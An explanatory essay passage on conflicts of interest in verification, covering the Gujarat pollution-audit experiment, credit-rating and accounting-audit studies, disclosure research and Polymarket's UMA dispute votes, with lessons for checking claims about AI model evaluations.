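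The written rules looked strict. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and low prices may explain why. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. In the incentive formula, the penalty F was severe, but the chance of detection p was close to zero because nobody repeated the measurements.

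The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 233 of them followed new rules while the other 240 kept the old ones. For the treated plants, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit and leave a small profit.
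- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

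Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the untreated plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the two systems directly.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants in the control group, 73% of the readings auditors reported were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% were above it. In the back-checks, 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

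The back-checks did not show the same bunching, as they would have if plants were saving money by cleaning up just enough to comply. The auditors also reported fewer very clean readings than the back-checks found. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number slightly below the limit was cheaper than measuring a very low one. So many auditors were probably inventing readings, not just lowering the high ones.

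The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the paper's regression estimates, which adjust for region.

| | Auditors reported | Back-checks found | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, old rules | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 |
| All pollutants, new rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 |
| Water pollutants, old rules | 81.1% | 53.8% | 27.3 |
| Water pollutants, new rules | 65.3% | 54.6% | 10.7 |
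| Air pollutants, old rules | 89.7% | 58.6% | 31.1 |
| Air pollutants, new rules | 69.7% | 73.1% | −3.4 |

Emissions vary from day to day, so a single mismatch doesn't prove that an auditor lied. But random variation would make the auditor's reading too high about as often as too low, and under the old rules the errors overwhelmingly favoured the plant. The new rules cut the overall gap by 81%, eliminating it for air pollutants but leaving more than a third of it for water. Even for particles, 39% of readings at plants under the new rules were just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

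Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and whether anyone might check their work. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a treated plant than at an untreated one. The difference across all firms was similar, at 15 points, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

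### Did the factories clean up?

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at the treated plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. An equivalent drop in biochemical oxygen demand, a water measure of how much oxygen microbes use to break down the waste, would be about 61 milligrams per litre. The plants' average was 191 and the limit was 30.

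This result is less certain than the one on honest reporting because it depends partly on a few untreated plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was only marginally significant.

The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the most polluting plants. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to punish extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit. Truthful audits apparently changed what a plant did only if the regulator was likely to punish it for the results. An honest evaluation of an AI model may similarly have little effect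 if nothing happens to a developer that fails.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. In January 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for its audits, according to 3ie, an organisation that supported the study. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people who double-check the audits might eventually collude with the auditors.

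### Which part did the work?

The treated plants got the whole package at once, so the experiment can't measure what each part contributed. The researchers doubt that the parts would work well alone. Auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned, and without back-checks they could take the higher fee and audit no better than before.

The accuracy pay is a partial exception because it began a year later. The pollution levels that auditors reported for treated plants then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after allowing for the downward trend during the first year. This suggests that paying for accuracy had its own effect. But at about the same time, the researchers also drew new auditors for the plants and showed auditors how the accuracy formula would have scored their first-year readings. Some auditors may have become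 more careful simply because they now knew their accuracy was being measured.

The bonus was also too small to make honesty profitable on a single audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that taking the measurements cost an extra 26,000 rupees or so, while the difference between the highest and lowest pay was 17,500. An auditor who invented every reading would have come out about 8,500 rupees ahead. Yet reports had already improved in the first year, when auditors earned nothing extra for accuracy. Auditors may have feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme, and they no longer had a client to please.

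There is tentative evidence that the back-checks had an effect of their own. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently been back-checked at one untreated plant reported more accurately at other untreated plants. They seem to have realised that checks could happen there too.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings provide a cleaner test of whether it matters who pays. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid for ratings, but the rating agency Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

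While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. This saved the typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest (in 1974 dollars). S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had just been adopting Moody's methods, the rise would probably have been more widespread.

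These results show that the payer matters, but not that the earlier ratings were right. Investors can also have a stake in the rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulators require some institutions to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so an institution that wants a risky, high-yield bond benefits from a generous rating. Charging investors instead of issuers may therefore just replace one conflict of interest with another. A fund for AI evaluation would have a similar problem if its contributors all wanted the same verdict.

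### Competition between raters

Politicians have often hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but its share grew faster in some industries than in others.

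Where Fitch had a larger share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings were also worse at predicting default. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

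Becker and Milbourn favor reputation as the explanation. An agency that inflates a rating pleases a client now but risks losing business later. If competition will shrink that later business anyway, the agency has less to lose. Punishment for a bad rating may also take years, because many bonds mature ten or even twenty years after agencies first rate them. Becker and Milbourn contrast the agencies with stock analysts, whose short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong and whose income comes indirectly from investors. Competition seems to make those analysts more accurate.

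Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the finding on ratings. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they also used Fitch's market share but allowed for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relationship between market share and the level of ratings. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway, though Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule this out, for example by predicting Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market share alone. It remains uncertain whether competition inflates ratings, but the evidence gives little reason to expect that having more AI evaluators would, by itself, make them stricter if developers could choose among them.

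### Consulting fees and warnings of failure

The most reassuring evidence comes from audits of company accounts. When auditors doubt that a client can stay in business, they must say so in the audit report. Clients hate these going-concern warnings because they can scare off lenders. Auditors who also sell a client consulting or tax advice have more to lose by issuing a warning, so one might expect them to issue fewer.

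DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link in American data between auditors' willingness to issue warnings and their fees for non-audit services, their audit fees or their total fees. They suggest that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the benefit of pleasing a client.

Later results are mixed, according to *The Effect of Non-Audit Fees and Industry Specialization* by Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange. One American study of 2004 to 2006 found fewer warnings where extra fees were higher, while another, of companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013, found no link. British studies also disagree. The paper's own study covers 1,791 observations of Australian companies, mostly in financial difficulty, from 2004 to 2013. Where extra fees were higher, auditors gave fewer warnings, but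 those warnings were more accurate.

Those two findings are compatible. Suppose 10 of 100 struggling companies will fail. An auditor who warns about 30 of them, including 7 of the 10, makes 26 mistakes: 23 false alarms and 3 missed failures. One who warns about 20, including 8 of the 10, makes 14 mistakes. Accountants argue that consulting work teaches them about a client and so improves their audits, and the Australian results fit that argument. The results also fit the possibility that companies able to afford more consulting are healthier in ways the data don't capture, and so are easier to judge.

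None of these researchers could assign fees at random. More importantly, the client paid the auditor in every case. The studies compare auditors who earn more from a client with auditors who earn less, so they can't show how either group would behave if someone other than the client paid them. They are good evidence that an extra consulting contract doesn't automatically corrupt an audit, but they don't contradict the results from Gujarat.

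DeFond and colleagues' explanation also depends on failure being visible. If a company collapses months after a clean audit report, its shareholders know to sue the auditor. A false pass for an AI model may never come to light, so lawsuits and reputation would probably restrain AI evaluators less than they restrain accountants.

### Bias that auditors don't notice

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that most compromised accountants, unlike an auditor who invents a reading, don't knowingly report something false. In their theory of "moral seduction", small pressures to see things the client's way build up over years, and the accountant never notices making a corrupt choice. If they are right, an auditor's sincere assurance of independence is worth little.

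Some of the evidence comes from an experiment with 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave them five accounting problems that the rules didn't clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the audited company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those told the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

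The roles were imaginary and no money depended on the answers, so a real client would presumably have more influence. The auditors also had reasons to be on guard, since the consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal. But when they gave their own view of the correct figures, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

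This experiment can't show whether the auditors believed their answers. To test that, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 members of the public to play the buyers and sellers of a company and their agents. The agents valued the company first publicly, then privately. They earned $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of experts had chosen. The private valuations were biased too, which suggests that the agents believed what they had said in public. But $3 is a small incentive, and none of these agents had professional training or a licence they could lose.

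In a 2002 article summarised by Management And Accounting Web, Don Moore and two co-authors argued that stricter accounting standards were unlikely to help, because even a little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgement.

The Gujarat auditors' behaviour looks more like deliberate lying, since some seem not to have taken the measurements at all. That may be why the reform worked so well. A back-check can expose an invented number, but it is less useful against a sincere and defensible reading of an ambiguous rule, because the second reviewer may only have a different opinion. Random assignment and central payment should help in both cases, because the auditor no longer has a client whose views they might come to share. An AI evaluation can involve both problems. Someone could invent a pass rate, and a friendly evaluator could sincerely but wrongly judge that a model "cannot replace" a specialist.

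### What disclosure does

Many rules for auditors and AI evaluators rely on disclosing conflicts, which is easy and uncontroversial. But in experiments by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, disclosure made advice worse. People guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who could see the jar better. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When they had to reveal this, they recommended higher values than when they could keep it secret, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate.

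There are two likely reasons. An adviser may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount the advice, or because they feel it is acceptable to mislead someone who has been warned. Listeners know that the advice is biased but don't know by how much.

The coin-jar experiments are an unusually hard test for disclosure, because the listener had only one adviser and couldn't consult anyone else. Disclosure should work better if the recipient can appoint someone else or order a second measurement. Cain's dissertation examines which settings make the problems of disclosure better or worse. A regulator choosing an AI evaluator could act on a disclosed conflict, while a member of the public reading a redacted audit report is closer to the position of the listener in the experiments.

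In June 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed to ban auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their clients. According to Moore and colleagues' 2006 paper, the large accounting firms lobbied hard and sharply increased their political donations, and the regulator settled for making companies disclose what they paid their auditors. The scandals at Enron and WorldCom still followed, and WorldCom had to cut its reported profits by $9 billion. Disclosure did give researchers such as DeFond and colleagues the data to test whether the fees mattered.

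### Which AI claims could someone check again?

In Gujarat, the back-checkers could return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Only some claims about AI systems can be rechecked this way.

| Developer's or evaluator's claim | What a second team could repeat | What it means if the results match |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 60% on a test | The same test, with the same saved model, software and computing time | The score is genuine under those conditions |
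| The graders marked the answers correctly | A random sample of the marking, without seeing the first marks | The graders applied the criteria consistently |
| The safeguards block 99% of harmful requests | The same attacks, plus some new ones | The safeguards work against those attacks |
| The company followed its testing procedure | A random sample of logs and staff interviews | The company followed it wherever the team looked |
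| The model gives novices little help with a dangerous task | A new trial with new volunteers | The finding is probably sound, if both trials were large |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | A new attempt to draw the ability out | Possibly only that both teams failed to find it |
| The overall risk of catastrophe is low | No single measurement | Two groups of experts agree |

For the claims near the top, AI is easier to back-check than pollution. Factory smoke changes within days, but a developer can store an exact copy of a model and let a second team test it months later. Both teams have to test the same version, though. Epoch AI's score for o3 was far below OpenAI's partly because they had tested different versions.

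Small samples can still mislead. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model completed a harmful task in 15 of 100 attempts, and the back-check finds 25 of 100. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time, so it would be unfair to punish the evaluator for it. With 400 attempts each, a gap of 10 percentage points would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Checking a fifth of the results, as in Gujarat, would be good at catching widespread cheating. If an evaluator had wrongly passed 50 of 1,000 answers, a check of 200 would find about ten of them. But if the evaluator had falsified one decisive test out of 20, a random check of four would catch it only 20% of the time. The evaluator would still come out ahead on average by lying unless the penalty were more than five times the gain. Back-checkers should therefore repeat every test that the verdict depends on and randomly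 sample the rest.

A missed dangerous ability is the hardest error to catch with a back-check. A second team can prove the first wrong by finding the ability, but finding nothing doesn't fully confirm that the model lacks it, because both teams may have used the same weak methods, much as model judges on a panel tend to make the same mistakes. Back-checks are therefore more informative if the second team has more time and better tools than the first, whereas the Gujarat colleges needed only the same equipment as the auditors.

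A regulator could also test evaluators by planting something for them to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which a supervisor secretly changes what a monitor should observe, then checks whether the monitor reports the change. They didn't need this in Gujarat, because pollution varies by itself. For AI, a regulator could have a developer train a hidden but harmless skill into a copy of a model, such as solving an obscure kind of puzzle, and see which evaluators report it. The regulator would know the right answer, which it never does for the real model. An evaluator who didn't report the skill either missed it through carelessness or incompetence, or found it and dishonestly kept quiet. The main weakness is that a planted skill may be easier to find than a natural one, so success would show only that an evaluator meets a minimum standard.

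Any of these checks would need a second team with no reason to protect or embarrass the first. Gujarat's back-checkers came from colleges certified to audit a different class of plant, so they would never compete with the auditors for work. The field of AI evaluation is so small that a back-checker would often be the evaluator's competitor or former colleague. Testers from outside the field, such as university laboratories or software-testing firms, could probably repeat a benchmark or regrade a sample of answers, but they would find it harder to repeat a search for dangerous abilities, which requires the scarcest expertise.

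Developers would also have to give the second team access. Even in Gujarat, where a plant that filed no audit risked closure, around 30% of the plants in the study filed none in a given year. There were signs that under the old rules the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to file. AI developers that grant access voluntarily can legally refuse a back-check.

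## Do staked voters settle disputes honestly?

UMA voters settle contested bets on Polymarket, and nobody routinely rechecks their rulings the way a second team could remeasure a chimney in Gujarat. But their votes and bets are both on public blockchains, so outsiders can often find out whether a voter had money on the outcome. Two newspapers tried this in May 2026 and got very different results.

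### One dispute in five, or 36 in 50

The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, Chepkova reports. Having an account doesn't give a voter a stake in a particular dispute, though. The Journal found a voter with a direct stake in only about one dispute in five. According to the newsletter Market Briefs, that was more than 300 disputes in a year when close to 2,000 contracts were disputed.

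Barron's randomly sampled 50 markets that UMA voters had settled over a recent four-month period. It found that 36 of them (72%) included voters with live bets on the outcome, and that in every case the vote matched the bet (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*).

A sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The different periods don't explain it either. More than 1,150 Polymarket markets went to arbitration between January and mid-May 2026. At the Barron's rate, over 800 of them would have involved a voter with a bet, which is more than twice the Journal's count for a whole year.

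The most likely explanation is that the newspapers matched voters to bets differently. People can vote from one wallet and trade from another, so an investigator must decide what proves that two wallets share an owner. A small difference in that standard can change the result a lot, because both newspapers counted a dispute if even one voter had a bet. If one voter in 500 has a bet that the investigator can detect, about 68% of disputes with 565 voters, the number who voted in a dispute over Iran in June, would include at least one such voter. If a stricter method detects only a fifth of those bets, the figure falls to 20%.

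Neither rate measures how much of the vote was conflicted. A dispute counts the same whether a voter had a $20 bet and a few tokens or a $200,000 bet and a tenth of the tokens. Both rates could also be too low, since a careful cheat would bet from a wallet with no visible link to the one they vote with.

### Why voting with one's bet proves little

Voters in the Barron's sample never voted against their own bets, but that doesn't show whether they voted honestly. Someone who honestly believes the answer is "No" will both buy "No" and vote "No", and so will a corrupt voter trying to win a bet on "No".

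An honest voter might still change their mind occasionally after reading the arguments. If that happened in one dispute in ten, the chance of seeing no exceptions in 36 disputes would be only about 2%. However, trading continues during the vote, so voters who change their minds can sell their shares before voting, leaving no live bet for Barron's to count.

An earlier investigation by the crypto news site DL News has the same limitation. It found that prominent members of a chat group for Polymarket traders had won thousands of dollars on disputed markets and rarely lost money on them. One member, who denied any wrongdoing, was among the ten biggest winners on seven such markets. These results could come from manipulation, but people who read the rules closely and know how UMA voters think should also do well when a market ends in a vote.

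The timing of the purchases would be better evidence. A voter who bought "No" weeks before a dispute and then votes "No" may have held that view all along. A voter who buys the losing side for a few cents once the outcome is clear, then votes for it, is harder to excuse. Liu and colleagues describe this as the basic attack on a settlement system. A large voter might also buy shares after deciding how to vote but before telling anyone. Even if the verdict were correct, the voter would be trading on information that other traders lacked.

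Investigators could also look at how people without bets voted in the same dispute. Suppose everyone who holds "No" shares votes "No". If 95% of the other voters do the same, the bets probably made little difference. If only 30% do, the bets may have swayed the holders, or traders may know the rules better than other voters. To separate these explanations, investigators could follow the same voters across many disputes and check whether they vote against the majority of people without bets more often when their own money is at risk. Duflo and colleagues made a similar comparison in Gujarat, where some audit firms worked under both the old rules and the new ones.

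A biased vote changes the verdict only if it is pivotal. If 70% of the vote backs "No" and 10 percentage points of that come from people who bet on "No", the remaining 60% falls short of UMA's 65% threshold, so without the biased votes the question would go to another round. If 90% backs "No", removing the same votes leaves 80%, and the verdict stands.

### The replies from UMA and Polymarket

UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Anyone can test this claim against the public record, and it is plausible for votes that end nearly unanimously. But subtracting the conflicted votes doesn't measure their full influence, because a large voter who announces a choice early may lead others to vote the same way.

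Polymarket replied that slashing discourages voters from giving a false answer "regardless of any external position a participant may hold." The penalty is too small for that. A voter with a twentieth of the roughly 30 million staked tokens would lose 0.1% of their stake for backing a losing answer, or about $765 at the May price, and a bet worth more than that would outweigh the penalty. Such a large voter has more reason to worry about the token's price, since a scandal that lowered it by 5% would cost them $38,000 of their roughly $765,000 stake. A small voter would lose little from either the penalty or the fall in price.

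Polymarket also said that only 0.21% of its markets had triggered a UMA vote in the past year. This fits the Journal's figures, since 2,000 contracts would be 0.21% of about 950,000. But most of the 950,000 attract little money or have an obvious answer. Market Briefs puts the money at stake in the disputed contracts at roughly $5 billion. Trading on Polymarket's main platform reached a monthly record of $10.7 billion in June 2026. If the $5 billion is trading volume, disputed contracts would account for about 4% of the money traded even if every month of the year had matched that record. That is nearly 20 times their share of markets.

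Many disputes are also routine. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges in their data arose because someone proposed an answer before the market was ready to resolve. In those cases voters only have to say that it is too early, and even a voter with a bet on the market could hardly say otherwise without being obviously wrong.

### A handful of wallets

In most disputes, the ten largest wallets hold more than half of the voting power, according to the Journal. The crypto exchange MEXC describes a similar analysis of more than 6,400 addresses that voted over three years. Nine wallets held half of the voting power and were on the winning side of nearly every dispute they took part in.

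That record follows almost automatically from the 65% threshold. No answer can pass if wallets with half of the staked tokens oppose it, so when the nine agree with one another, they either win or force another round. They would have the same record whether they were colluding, always right, or each choosing the answer they expected everyone else to choose.

The nine also cannot impose an answer with half of the tokens, because they would need another 15 percentage points from other voters. The number of wallets only roughly indicates the number of people, since one person can own several wallets and one wallet can vote on behalf of several owners.

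### Two disputes about Ukraine

Voters made the clearest error of the well-known disputes in the 2025 market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States. They ruled "Yes" when no agreement was in place, an error that ambiguity can't explain. They should have answered that the proposal came too early.

Self-interest might lead voters to a wrong verdict even if they have no bet on the outcome. Rahman and colleagues use the Polymarket dispute over the mineral deal to illustrate how. When large token holders visibly back a wrong answer early in a vote, other voters may go along with it to avoid having their stakes slashed. To show that bets drove the verdict, someone would have to trace the large holders' trades in the $7 million market.

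Whatever the cause, the traders who lost had no remedy within the system. Liu and colleagues point out that any fall in the token's price is unrelated to the profit from corrupting a particular market and doesn't compensate the people who lost money.

The wording of the market on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit, by contrast, was unclear. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) values that market at $237 million. Even voters with no bets could have disagreed, so the "No" verdict is not evidence of corruption.

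It isn't evidence of honesty either, because a vague question gives a voter with a bet the most freedom to defend whichever answer pays them. They may also come to believe that answer, as people paid to value a company apparently did in Moore and colleagues' experiment. A comparison of voters with and without shares would be especially useful, but nobody seems to have published one.

### A call between Trump and Xi

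In March 2026 traders bet about $12 million on whether Donald Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, that month. When reporters asked Trump, two weeks into a war with Iran, whether he had spoken to Xi about it, he answered, "I have." Chinese state media often report calls between the two leaders, but they never confirmed this one. Voters could reasonably disagree about whether Trump's word was enough to settle the bet.

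On the evening of 29 March, the implied chance of "Yes" began to climb and peaked at 96.5%, although there was no fresh news about a call. Devor suggests that the market moved because a voter with roughly 10% of the vote had announced on Discord that they were voting "Yes". UMA's ballot is secret, but voters can still reveal their own choices.

Polymarket then published a clarification saying there was no "consensus of credible reporting" that Trump had spoken to Xi in March. Voters switched sides, the odds flipped, and the market resolved to "No". Two of the "No" voters had bets that paid out on that answer, but the clarification explains the result much better than their bets do, because it changed dozens of votes.

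The voters who switched may have found Polymarket's reasoning convincing, or they may only have expected others to follow it, which is reason enough to switch under UMA's rules. A statement from Polymarket gives voters an obvious answer to agree on, so the platform can effectively decide a close case without casting a vote.

This also makes advance knowledge of a clarification valuable. When "Yes" stood at 96.5%, a "No" share cost about 3.5 cents, and it later paid $1, or 28 times as much. There is no evidence that anyone at Polymarket traded on the clarification, or that the voter who announced "Yes" bought shares beforehand, but either would have been profitable.

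Late clarifications seem to be fairly unusual. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,549 official clarifications among 185,550 Polymarket questions created up to the end of November 2025. Because a clarification can apply to more than one round of a question, these produced 1,711 clarification-round pairs. In 83% of the pairs, Polymarket published the clarification after the round had opened but before anyone had proposed an answer. Traders may already have bought shares under the earlier wording, but no dispute over the answer had begun.

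### Strategy's bitcoin sale

Another clarification led to a lawsuit. Polymarket users traded more than $60 million on whether Strategy, a company known for accumulating bitcoin, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May, and disclosed the sale in an official filing on 1 June.

The disagreement was over whether people had to know about the sale by 31 May, or whether it only had to happen by then. Nobody seriously doubted the sale itself, and versions of the same question with deadlines in June and December resolved to "Yes" without a dispute. Polymarket told voters that confirmation from outside the market's timeframe "does not qualify", and on 3 June the vote ended in "No".

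The "Yes" side has the better argument on the plain wording of the question, because selling and announcing a sale are different events. Polymarket can reply that a market can never safely pay anyone without some cut-off for evidence. But Polymarket could have written that cut-off into the rules before people traded.

There is little public evidence of self-interested voting. The Defiant mentions a trader who bet $19,610 on "Yes" and stood to receive about $200,000, but there is no sign that this person voted. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of which voters held shares. "No" was already trading at about 89 cents before the vote, so traders expected this result. Their expectation is consistent with voters reading the rules sincerely, deferring to Polymarket's bulletin, or both.

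Some critics concluded that software should settle these markets instead. The Defiant describes a rival system on the trading platform Hyperliquid, in which automated newsfeed software determines the outcome without a token vote. This would remove the voters' conflict of interest, but someone would still have had to tell the software whether to use the sale date or the filing date.

Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket in a New York state court on 3 July. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that they accuse it of breach of contract and deceptive practices. They argue that Polymarket changed the question after the fact, and they seek damages including the $1 per share that a "Yes" verdict would have paid. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026)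 lists the defendants as two Polymarket companies, the chief executive, Shayne Coplan, and the chief marketing officer. The list omits UMA and its voters, so the plaintiffs evidently hold Polymarket responsible for the verdict. By early December 2026, no ruling or settlement was publicly known.

AI developers can clarify their own questions in the same way. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in July 2026, when its models were already close to it. Even a sensible clarification gives outsiders good reason to be suspicious if its author can see which answer it will produce.

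### How the Iran market ended

In June 2026 Polymarket had to settle whether the United States and Iran had agreed to a "permanent peace deal". The dispute centred on the contract with a 15 June deadline, which voters resolved to "Yes". The widely reported figure of $345 million covered trading on several possible dates (Bloomberg Tax, *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market*, 2026).

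The question was ambiguous because it was unclear whether the deal was permanent and when it was made. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* explains that the two countries' memorandum declared an "immediate and permanent end" to military operations, but also gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Both governments had announced a deal by 15 June, but the official signing was on 17 June. The rules, as Ynetnews summarises them, required either a signing or announcements from both governments that they had signed. The losing side therefore had a stronger argument about the date than about the word "permanent".

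Under the rules, the verdict depended on what the agreement said, so a promise of permanent peace could count even if the peace later failed. Fighting did resume, which makes the verdict look absurd in hindsight.

Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300 on the bet, analysed the vote and found that the seven largest voters held 50.3% of the votes and all chose "Yes". He also linked at least three wallets that had bet on "Yes" to wallets that voted for it. Ynetnews concludes that seven people effectively decided the matter.

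The other votes don't support that conclusion. While voting was still under way, more than 99% of the voting power had backed "Yes", according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). If the final count was similar, at least 98% of the votes outside the top seven also went to "Yes", and it would have won easily without the top seven. The smaller voters may have followed the large ones, or they may have read the memorandum and agreed. Their near-unanimity is a little surprising on a question that divided traders so sharply, and it suggests that many voted for the likely winner.

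A group of losing traders threatened to take Polymarket to court over the Iran verdict and said it had ignored dozens of their emails. After an earlier UMA vote, however, Polymarket declared that UMA had "got this resolution wrong" and refunded traders. Such refunds protect traders when the vote fails, but Polymarket decides when to offer them.

### Screening the people who propose answers

On 5 September 2025, Polymarket began enforcing its whitelist of proposers on some markets to reduce disputes. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals then fell by 59% and disputes by 68%, compared with August.

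These figures come from an interested party and compare one month with another. The mix of markets may have changed between the two months, and Polymarket chooses which markets use the whitelist. Oddly, disputes fell by 68%, while incorrect proposals fell by only 59%. People may have raised fewer pointless objections, or they may have left a larger share of the incorrect proposals unchallenged.

Nechepurenko's count provides an outside check. Polymarket has used several versions of the software that connects its markets to UMA, and the managed version is the one that can enforce a whitelist:

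| Version of the software | Proposals | Disputes | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, open to all proposers | 27,831 | 711 | 2.6% |
| V3.1, open to all proposers | 12,916 | 102 | 0.8% |
| Version for linked questions, open to all proposers | 60,546 | 625 | 1.0% |
| V4, managed | 55,132 | 144 | 0.3% |

Disputes were about ten times as common under V2 as under the managed version. But V3.1, which had no whitelist, had a dispute rate less than a third of V2's, so something other than the whitelist must explain much of that difference. The managed version had 67% fewer disputes per proposal than V3.1, which is very close to UMA's figure. Even this comparison can't show that the whitelist caused the drop, because the versions handled different questions at different times, and Nechepurenko could not establish whether Polymarket enforced the whitelist on every question that used the managed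 version.

The whitelist probably reduces careless and premature proposals, but it does much less about conflicts of interest. A proposer with a good record can still hold a bet, and the whitelist doesn't change who votes. The initial list of 37 addresses included employees of Polymarket and Risk Labs, as The Block reported when UMA announced it. By November 2025 the list had grown to 177 addresses, after UMA relaxed the entry requirements.

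The whitelist also hasn't kept the number of votes down as trading has grown. Market Briefs reports that 230 Polymarket contracts went to a UMA ruling in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, when the whitelist was already in force. The smart contracts OpenZeppelin audited in July kept the token vote as the last resort. In early December, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) described another market that went to final review after two disputed proposals.

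### Other ways to settle a bet

Augur and Kleros might show whether different voting rules produce more honest verdicts, but nobody seems to have compared their voters' bets with their votes, as the newspapers did for UMA. Liu and colleagues group Augur with UMA because in both systems the winning vote defines the correct answer. They consider designs with a trusted operator safer. These include Kalshi, whose staff rule on its markets, and Reality.eth, where people post bonds behind their answers but an operator makes the final decision. Their judgement assumes that the operator is honest, so it doesn't address what happens when the operator has a stake.

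Kalshi told Barron's that it avoids disputes by "crafting carefully worded contracts". One of those contracts let traders bet on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office before 1 April 2026. US-Israeli airstrikes killed him on 28 February. Kalshi refused to resolve the market to "Yes", citing a clause that excluded deaths. Yellow's *Kalshi Faces Class Action Over $54M Khamenei Market After Invoking 'Death Carveout'* (2026) reports that traders then filed a proposed class action over $54 million in payouts.

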